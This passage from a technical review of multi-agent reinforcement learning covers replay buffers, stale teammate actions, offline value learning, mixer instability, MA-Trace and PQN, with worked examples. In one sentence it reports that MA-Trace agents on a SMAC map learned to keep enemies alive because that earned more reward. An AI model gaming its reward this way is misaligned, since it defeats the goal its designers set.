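Tilbury and colleagues trained MADDPG online on the xy game with replay buffers of different sizes. With the smallest buffer, the policies followed a nearly optimal path. Larger buffers led to worse paths because the recorded actions were further from the current policies. Yet the agents reached a high reward with every buffer size, since new plays kept replacing or diluting the old ones. In this game, the online version of the failure slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

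FACMAC, the factorised variant of MADDPG (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020), still updates its policies from recorded situations but takes every agent's action from the current policies. In the xy game this gives the correct slopes. Peng and colleagues made the same change to MADDPG in a continuous game where the reward rises only along a narrow path that both agents must follow together. The original MADDPG got stuck within 200,000 steps, while the changed version reliably found the best policy.

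They also argue that the new update, by optimising the whole joint action at once, lets a team leave a point where no agent gains by moving alone. For a smooth Q-function, however, the joint gradient is just the agents' individual gradients combined, so it is zero whenever they all are. The improvement more likely comes from the switch to teammates' current policies.

Its effect on larger online tasks varied:

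- On a simulated swimmer with two agents, the change made no difference. With ten agents, it helped considerably when the Q-function was factorised.
- On the SMAC map MMM2, it improved FACMAC, but MADDPG learned nothing useful with either update.
- In continuous control, FACMAC performed about as well as a Q-learning method that used the same factorisation and had no separate policy update.

Old teammate actions therefore do some harm online, but the structure of the Q-function often matters more.

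Offline, switching to current teammates has its own cost. The joint action it produces may be missing from the dataset, and no later play will correct a wrong estimate of its value. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the teammates' recorded actions for this reason. In their tests on a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, they found this choice critical to their method's success. (They attribute the alternative, with all actions from current policies, to MADDPG, although MADDPG's published algorithm also uses recorded teammates.)

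Shao and colleagues adapt conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. If the whole team is treated as a single agent, this penalty grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each agent always takes an action that it took half the time in the data. The mismatch that sets the penalty is 1 for one agent, 2⁵ − 1 = 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Their method instead varies one agent's action at a time and averages the penalties, so the mismatch stays at 1.

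With expert data on the SMAC map 5m_vs_6m, their method won 84% of battles, while the joint penalty won 1%. On 6h_vs_8z, they won 70% and 0%. Imitating the recorded actions won 82% and 60% on the two maps, so on these datasets their method mostly succeeded by not damaging a policy that the data already contained.

### Bringing the data closer to the current policies

Tilbury and colleagues propose to keep the recorded actions but sample more often those that resemble what the team would do now. Their sampling priority is

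max( exp(−αd²), ε )

where d is the distance between the recorded and current joint actions, α controls how fast the priority falls, and ε keeps every record available. Suppose α is 1 and the current joint action is (0.5, 0.5). A recorded play at (0.4, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2, adding the two differences, and a priority of 0.96. One at (0.8, −0.9) has a distance of 1.7 and a priority of 0.06.

In Twin Peaks, with data centred on one peak, MADDPG with this sampling found the best joint action at every spread tested. Tilbury and colleagues then applied it to two-agent HalfCheetah, using two datasets and ten seeds. The sampled actions were closer to the current policies than under uniform sampling, and the researchers report that the method also reduced miscoordination. The reduction is harder to establish here than in the small games, because a robot's return can improve for other reasons.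 The researchers acknowledge that a good distance measure is hard to find when actions have many dimensions.

The method needs suitable records to choose from. In the first xy example, every recorded play is near (1, −1), so no sampling rule could supply a teammate action with a different sign.

In *CODA*, Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) generate new records instead. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on the team's recorded trajectories. During policy training, they steer the model towards actions that the current policies are likely to take. On the xy game, MADDPG failed even though its data covered the whole range of actions, and it still failed with extra data from an unsteered model. Training succeeded on both the xy game and Twin Peaks once the generated data followed the policies.

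Training on data generated to have high Q-values also appeared to solve the xy game, but only because one agent hit the limit of its range and stopped moving. The same approach failed on Twin Peaks, where the limits don't have this effect, so good examples alone did not fix the update.

In the robot tasks, the steered data helped most with datasets that included expert play, and did no better than unsteered data with medium and poor datasets. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the policies improved, they moved outside what the datasets covered, so missing data would again be the limit.

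### When the mixing network diverges

Value learning can also break down offline. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) trained three kinds of Q-function on expert recordings of a simulated ant controlled by two agents. Training stayed stable with separate Q-functions and with a VDN-style sum. With a QMIX-style mixing network, the estimated values grew exponentially and the training loss rose by several orders of magnitude.

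They trace this to the mixer's Jacobian, the list of derivatives ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ that describes how strongly the joint value responds to each utility. Their simplified analysis looks at the gap between Q_tot and the target network's estimate. For a single derivative J and learning rate α, each update multiplies this gap by roughly

1 − 2α(1 − γJ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a derivative of 0.5 multiplies the gap by 0.90 at each update, so it shrinks. A derivative of 2 multiplies it by 1.20, which makes it about six times larger after ten updates. With several agents, the gap grows when γ times the Jacobian's norm exceeds 1. The norm is the largest change in Q_tot that a unit-length change in the utilities can cause.

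Taken literally, this condition also predicts that VDN will be unstable. VDN's derivatives are fixed at 1, so with two agents their norm is √2 and γ times the norm is 1.40, yet VDN was stable. The analysis is better read as a reason to worry about derivatives that can grow during training, as a mixing network's can.

The policy update adds a second feedback loop. Its gradient grows with the size of the Q-values, so inflated values cause large policy changes, which feed into the next targets. Lee and colleagues first normalised only the values in the policy update, which slowed the growth but did not stop it.

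Scale-invariant value normalisation, their full remedy, also changes the loss for the Q-function. For each batch, it computes the mean μ of the Q_tot estimates and their average absolute distance σ from that mean. It subtracts μ from both the estimate and its target y and divides by σ, so the loss becomes

(Q_tot − y)² / σ²

Suppose a batch contains estimates of 90, 100, 100 and 110, so μ is 100 and σ is 5. An estimate of 100 with a target of 104 contributes 16 to the ordinary loss and 0.64 to the normalised one. If every value were ten times larger, its contribution to the ordinary loss would rise to 1,600, but its contribution to the normalised loss would still be 0.64. The learner treats μ and σ as constants when it computes gradients, so normalising does not change the best fit to a given set of targets.

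With this normalisation, the mixer's values stayed stable throughout training, and the ant earned returns comparable to those in the expert data. The method limits the size of the updates, but it adds no information about joint actions missing from the data.

The instability also occurs online, as the runaway QMIX values in Pan and colleagues' predator task show. The penalty that stopped them relied on the full observed return. A version with an n-step return failed because that return still ended in an inflated estimate. Lee and colleagues did not test their normalisation in training that was online from the start, so it is unknown whether controlling the scale would be enough there.

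### Which design choices mattered

A stable mixer is useful because adding up the agents' values can give wrong estimates even for simple payoffs. In a two-step game that Lee and colleagues use, one agent first chooses between a safe state that always gives a reward of 7 and a risky one. The risky state gives 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. With all joint actions equally common in the data, the best additive fit estimates the reward of 8 as 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5, so VDN chooses the safe state, whereas the mixer obtained the 8.

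For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues did 16,384 training runs on four continuous-control tasks. They combined four kinds of Q-function with three ways of training it and two ways of deriving policies from it. Each combination of task, training method and policy method allowed a comparison of the Q-functions, and the normalised mixer came first or second in 17 of these 24 comparisons. A fully central Q-function was less consistent, and VDN's additive form limited its performance.

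How the Q-function was trained mattered much less. Targets based on the current policy's next action did slightly worse than two alternatives that stayed closer to the recorded actions.

The policy step had a larger effect. One option maximises the Q-value while penalising departures from the recorded actions. The other, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, meaning they turned out better than expected. With its strength setting at 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.72 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. Weighted imitation was more reliable than maximising the Q-value, which sometimes did well on expert data but often failed sharply, probably because small departures by individual agents combined into joint actions missing from the dataset.

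These rankings use the best result for each combination, which favours methods whose results vary widely. The tasks also gave frequent rewards and, as Lee and colleagues point out, required only fairly weak interaction between agents. In discrete-action tests, the four kinds of Q-function performed similarly on SMAC, but the mixer did better on two SMACv2 tasks.

The advice about the policy step may not hold once agents can play again, because the caution that protects a team offline can limit what it gains from new experience. Lee and colleagues trained policies offline for 500,000 steps, then for another 500,000 using only newly collected data. Policies trained by weighted imitation mostly kept their earlier performance, while those trained by direct maximisation often improved, though some got worse.

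### The tandem effect

An agent can fail to learn from another agent's data even when it has no teammates. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of DQN-style agents on 57 Atari games. Only the "active" agent chose actions, but the "passive" agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

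Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect. The data contain mostly the active agent's preferred actions and little about the alternatives. If the passive network slightly overvalues an alternative, the passive agent will choose it when it plays, but the outcome never enters its training data.

Bootstrapping made the errors larger but did not cause the effect. When the passive network received exactly the same targets as the active one, its overestimation disappeared, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games. In a harsher test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy's performance collapsed in most games. This also happened when they trained it on complete observed returns, without bootstrapping, so the deadly triad cannot be the explanation.

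In the xy game, by contrast, every value is correct and the error comes from whose actions the learner combines. Offline teams can have both problems, and fixing one may make the other worse, as the choice between recorded and current teammates shows.

When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared. Online teams normally collect all their own data, so the tandem effect in its pure form should not apply to them. Ostrovski and colleagues studied only single agents, so we can't infer from their 50% figure how much fresh joint experience a team needs.

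## How fresh the data must be and how often it can be reused

A large replay buffer makes the training data older and lets the learner train on each transition many times. Either effect could harm a team that is still collecting experience. Experiments with PPO can increase data reuse while keeping the data recent, and running Q-learning on fresh data can help show whether value learning itself is the problem.

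### Repeated passes over a fresh batch

PPO reuses data by making several passes over each batch. Yu and colleagues say that practitioners in single-agent continuous control commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and make tens of passes. On SMAC, however, MAPPO performed well with only 5 or 10 passes. With 15, it consistently learned a worse policy and did particularly badly on MMM2 and corridor.

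Splitting the batch also hurt MAPPO. It got its best results on 22 of the 23 maps when every update used the whole batch, and with four mini-batches it failed on all the maps selected for the test. Data reuse does not explain this harm, because with ten passes over the data, each transition enters ten updates whether or not the batch is split. With four mini-batches, the networks take 40 steps instead of 10, and each step uses a quarter of the data, so its gradient is about twice as noisy.

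Looser clipping also often made the final policies worse. With the clipping range ε at 0.05, MAPPO learned slowly on several maps, but its final performance was consistently high and varied less between runs than with ε at 0.2 (the usual value for single agents), 0.3 or 0.5. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping ε below 0.2.

PPO clips each agent's probabilities separately, so small changes by each agent can combine into a large change in their joint behavior. If five agents each become 20% more likely to repeat a recorded action, their joint action becomes 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as likely. With a clipping limit of 5% instead of 20%, the factor is only 1.3. For 27 agents, the factor is about 137 with a 20% limit and 3.7 with a 5% limit.

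Yu and colleagues hypothesise that extra passes and loose clipping hurt performance by increasing non-stationarity, because both let the agents' policies change more in each round. They did not test this directly. A single PPO agent can also overfit a batch if it trains on it for too long. The same ε also limited changes to the value function, so the clipping results may partly reflect value learning. A more direct test would let one agent make 15 passes while its teammates stayed fixed. If that agent still did worse than with fewer passes, its teammates' learning could not be the reason.

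The results on the particle tasks are inconclusive. In the two easier tasks, every setting led to the same final result, and 15 passes sped up learning. In "spread", fewer passes and undivided batches worked best. But "spread" is harder and has more agents than the other two, so either difference could explain the result.

MAPPO's final performance was poor below a critical batch size. Above that size, agents trained with larger batches sometimes needed more environment steps to reach the same win rate. With a fixed number of passes over each batch, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per environment step, so very large batches waste experience.

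In the SMAC experiments of Hu and colleagues, QMIX scored higher with more updates per sample. QMIX draws each batch from thousands of stored episodes, so extra updates probably carry less risk of overfitting to a few recent games. MAPPO's limit on data reuse therefore need not apply to methods with a replay buffer.

### Correcting for slightly old data

On-policy data can become slightly old even without a replay buffer. When many workers play in parallel, the learner has often updated its policy by the time their data reach it. Zawalski, Osiński and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt V-trace, a single-agent correction for this delay, to teams. Their method, MA-Trace, trains the value function towards

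v(t) = V(s(t)) + Σ γᵏ c(t) … c(t+k−1) ρ(t+k) δ(t+k)

The sum runs over the next few steps k, and δ is the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s). The weights c and ρ are importance ratios for the recorded joint action, capped, usually at 1, as in Retrace.

The limit reduces variance but introduces bias. Zawalski and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the value of a policy between the old one and the current one. With a limit of 1, this policy chooses each action in proportion to the smaller of its old and current probabilities. Suppose an agent used to choose A and B equally often and now chooses A 90% of the time. The smaller probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so the updates learn the value of a policy that chooses A about 83% of the time.

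The proof also shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − (1 − γ)β, where β is a lower bound on the average weight ρ. The average weight is 0.6 in the example, but it falls to 0.27 if five agents all change their behaviour in this way, which cuts the guaranteed progress per round by more than half. The correction works much better when delays are small. If each of the five agents has only moved from choosing A 88% of the time to 90%, the average weight stays above 0.9.

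Zawalski and colleagues tested MA-Trace on 14 SMAC maps with ten seeds each, training for three days or until the method converged. Its median win rate was 99% on 27m_vs_30m and 98% on MMM2, but only 78% on 5m_vs_6m, where MAPPO had reached 89%. On 3s_vs_5z it won no battles, because the agents learned that keeping the enemies alive earned more reward than killing them.

Training with 30 workers was unstable and ended with poor results when the weights were left out. With the weights, adding workers sped up data collection almost proportionally and did not reduce the quality of the final policies. So even a short delay can do serious harm if the learner doesn't correct for it. But V-trace addressed the same problem for single agents, and the experiment does not show that delay harms teams more than single agents.

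Zawalski and colleagues leave open whether MA-Trace's importance weights also help with the non-stationarity that teammates cause. MA-Trace needed more samples than the methods they compared it with, which they attribute partly to its on-policy design. GPAE, a per-agent advantage estimator, later gained much more from stored data by limiting each agent's own importance ratio separately from its teammates' ratios.

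An agent can also learn from its teammates' experience. MAPPO with a shared network trains one policy on everyone's data, while HAPPO trains each agent only on its own. In *Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which an agent may use a teammate's data only if its updated policy stays close to that teammate's policy. They warn that unrestricted sharing can do harm when agents have conflicting goals, even if their observations and actions have the same form. They report better results and faster convergence than existing methods on SMAC and football. Sharing gives each agent more data without making the data older, but it again depends on the policies being similar.

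### Why Q-learning can be stable without a target network

Fresh data alone do not make values easy to learn. In "spread", where returns range from below −200 to 0, MAPPO needed to rescale its value targets by their running mean and standard deviation to perform well. Q-learning can also become unstable when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination known as the deadly triad. PQN omits the large buffer and target network that help stabilize DQN, and Gallici and colleagues derive a condition under which learning remains stable without them.

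Let x be a state and action, and x′ the next state and action. Pick any direction in which the network's weights could move, and let g(x) be how fast Q(x) changes in that direction. Learning is stable if, for every direction, the sum of two terms is negative:

- **Off-policy term:** γ E[ g(x′) g(x) ] − E[ g(x)² ]
- **Nonlinear term:** E[ TD error × curvature of Q(x) in that direction ]

E denotes the average over the training data. When the sum is negative, sufficiently small updates move the weights closer, on average, to a fixed point, where the expected update is zero. The off-policy term compares two effects of changing the weights. The change moves the estimate, which normally closes the gap to its target, but it also moves the target, because the target contains the estimate for x′.

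In the earlier two-state example, the estimates are w and 2w, so g is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, the off-policy term is 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1² = 0.98. Because this is positive, w grows without limit. On-policy data also include the exit from the second state, which contributes −2² = −4. The average is then −1.51, so learning is stable. The nonlinear term is zero because both estimates are linear in w.

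With on-policy data, x′ comes from the same distribution as x in the long run, so the average of g(x′)² equals that of g(x)². This guarantees that the off-policy term is negative. With off-policy data, g(x′) can be much larger than g(x). If the second state's estimate were 10w, the term would be 8.9.

### How layer normalisation limits the problem

For each input, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a network layer's outputs, divides by their standard deviation and, in the version that Gallici and colleagues analyse, also divides by the square root of the number of outputs. If a layer outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, the normalised values are about −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67, and their squares add up to 1. Multiplying all four outputs by a hundred would not change the result.

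The Q-value is a weighted sum of these normalised outputs after an activation function whose slope is at most L. Consider a change of length 1 in the weights of this final sum. The size of g(x′) cannot exceed L, whatever the next state is. Writing g for the size of g(x), the off-policy term is at most

γLg − g²

This is largest when g = γL/2, where it equals (γL/2)². With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the maximum is 0.245, regardless of which policy collected the data.

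The nonlinear term and the contribution of the earlier weights both shrink as the layer gets wider. A small penalty on the size of the final weights can cancel the remaining 0.245. Gallici and colleagues prove that with LayerNorm and this penalty, any sufficiently wide network of the type they analyse satisfies the stability condition, even with off-policy data and no target network.

On Baird's counterexample, most of the stabilizing effect came from LayerNorm, and the penalty made little difference on its own. In the other experiments, training was stable without the penalty.

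Even with this guarantee, the Q-values at a fixed point can be inaccurate. The proof also covers only a single Q-function and assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, but that distribution changes as teammates learn. If n agents share a network and VDN adds up their utilities, the same calculation multiplies the ceiling by n², raising it from 0.245 to 6.1 for five agents. This is a worst case, and training may remain stable anyway, but the ceiling still depends on team size even when each utility is normalised.

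### PQN and its results with teams

PQN learns from λ-returns on the short stretches of play that its many copies of the environment have just produced. Like PPO, it can make several passes over a batch before discarding it. For teams, Gallici and colleagues combine PQN with VDN. The settings differed between benchmarks:

| | SMAX | Overcooked | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the game | 128 | 64 | 1,024 |
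| Steps per copy in each batch | 128 | 16 | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mini-batches per pass | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Normalisation | Batch | Layer | Layer |

PQN used each batch of data four times on SMAX and on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and once on Hanabi. On SMAX, each batch held 16,384 time steps, split into 16 mini-batches of 1,024. MAPPO did badly when its batches were split into just four mini-batches, so PQN appears to tolerate splitting better, although the two methods used different batch sizes and ran on different versions of the benchmark.

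Gallici and colleagues averaged their team results over ten seeds. Across nine popular SMAX maps, PQN with VDN won more often than MAPPO and QMIX. In the hardest battles, it learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while QMIX took an hour. They left out maps with more than 20 agents because QMIX's buffer would not fit in GPU memory. On Overcooked, PQN with VDN beat both PPO and a version of VDN with a replay buffer.

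In two-player Hanabi, it averaged about 24 points, close to the scores Yu and colleagues listed for MAPPO and for VDN with replay. The main gain was in learning speed, since it needed far fewer samples than MAPPO. Training also ran about four times faster than with a replay-based system and used about 250 GB less memory.

These results weaken the idea that off-policy methods struggle in teams because they bootstrap from a maximum over actions. PQN keeps that maximum and VDN's restriction to sums of per-agent values, yet competes with PPO on all three benchmarks. However, SMAX recreates SMAC's nearly monotonic battles, so success there does not mean that PQN with VDN would solve the 3 × 3 game.

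PQN's advantage over the older off-policy methods is harder to explain. Compared with QMIX on SMAX, PQN has no replay buffer or target network, adds normalisation and λ-returns, and replaces the mixing network with a sum. Hu and colleagues had already shown that λ-returns can speed up QMIX. The stability proof also does not cover the batch normalisation that PQN used on SMAX, which rescales each output using statistics from the whole batch.

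### What happens when the buffer comes back

Gallici and colleagues tested the effect of adding a buffer of a million transitions to PQN. Final performance was the same, but training took about six times as long, probably because the learner had to keep fetching random entries from about 30 GB of stored data. They do not name the task, but the buffer size and the slowdown match their figures for Craftax, a single-agent adventure game. Craftax has no teammates whose behaviour could make old data misleading, so the test does not show whether a buffer would have harmed PQN on SMAX or Overcooked.

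Another experiment tested how far the data can depart from the greedy policy. On ten Atari games, the agent took random actions 100% of the time at the start of training and 70% of the time at the end. It still learned, though less well than with less exploration. The data were fresh but very off-policy, so stale data and off-policy data can have quite different effects.

Learning without replay can also require more samples. After 200 million Atari frames, PQN scored 191 on this set of games, compared with 165 for PPO and 239 for Rainbow, a heavily engineered descendant of DQN that uses a replay buffer. PQN needed 400 million frames to reach 243, but it took only two hours, while Rainbow took about 100 hours for its 200 million. The extra frames are worthwhile in a fast simulator because they save time overall, but for a team of real robots, they could cost far more than the computation.

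### How often to replay, and how recent the data should be

Fresh data has some benefit even when an agent learns alone. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* measures this benefit in single-agent tasks. It defines replay volume as updates per environment step times batch size, which is roughly how many times each transition is used on average. With a batch size of 256, a learner that makes two updates per step has a replay volume of 512, and one that updates every sixteenth step has a volume of 16.

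The sampler it recommends favours recent data without excluding the rest. Position i in a full buffer of N transitions, counted from the oldest, has a probability proportional to

2^(αi / (N − 1))

With α = 10, the setting in the main experiments, the sampling probability doubles with each newer tenth of the buffer. About half of all draws then come from the newest tenth, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. At a replay volume of 16, the learner gets about eight transitions from that tenth per environment step instead of 1.6. At a replay volume of 512, uniform sampling already provides about 51, which is plenty of recent data.

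The experiments fit this reasoning. On 13 simulated humanoid tasks, the researchers varied the number of updates per step from 2 to 1/16 and, separately, the batch size from 256 to 16. The two samplers performed similarly at high replay volumes, and the recent-data sampler's advantage grew as the volume fell. With DQN on 56 Atari games, where the replay volume was 8, the recent-data sampler improved a measure of learning speed by 18.9%. With a method that already replayed heavily, the improvement over 30 tasks was only 1.2%.

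Recent data did not always help. The researchers compared three ways of sampling that gave the same average recency and measured how much each improved learning over uniform sampling from a million transitions:

| Sampling method | Change in learning performance |
|---|---|
| Smooth preference for recent data, a million transitions | +12.9% |
| Uniform sampling, about 300,000 transitions | +4.6% |
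| ERE, a method that concentrates sharply on recent data | −41.4% |

The smooth sampler still drew from the whole buffer, whereas ERE drew from a narrower range and did much worse. Foerster and colleagues also found that variety mattered in StarCraft, where independent agents trained without replay overfitted to their own recent play.

These findings suggest that QMIX may benefit from a small buffer partly because of a general property of replay that also affects single agents. Hu and colleagues, who recommended the small buffer, explained it by the large number of joint actions. But a smaller buffer also helped in the table's experiment, which had only one agent. QMIX often collects data from several copies of the game at once, which lowers its replay volume and makes the age of each sample matter more.
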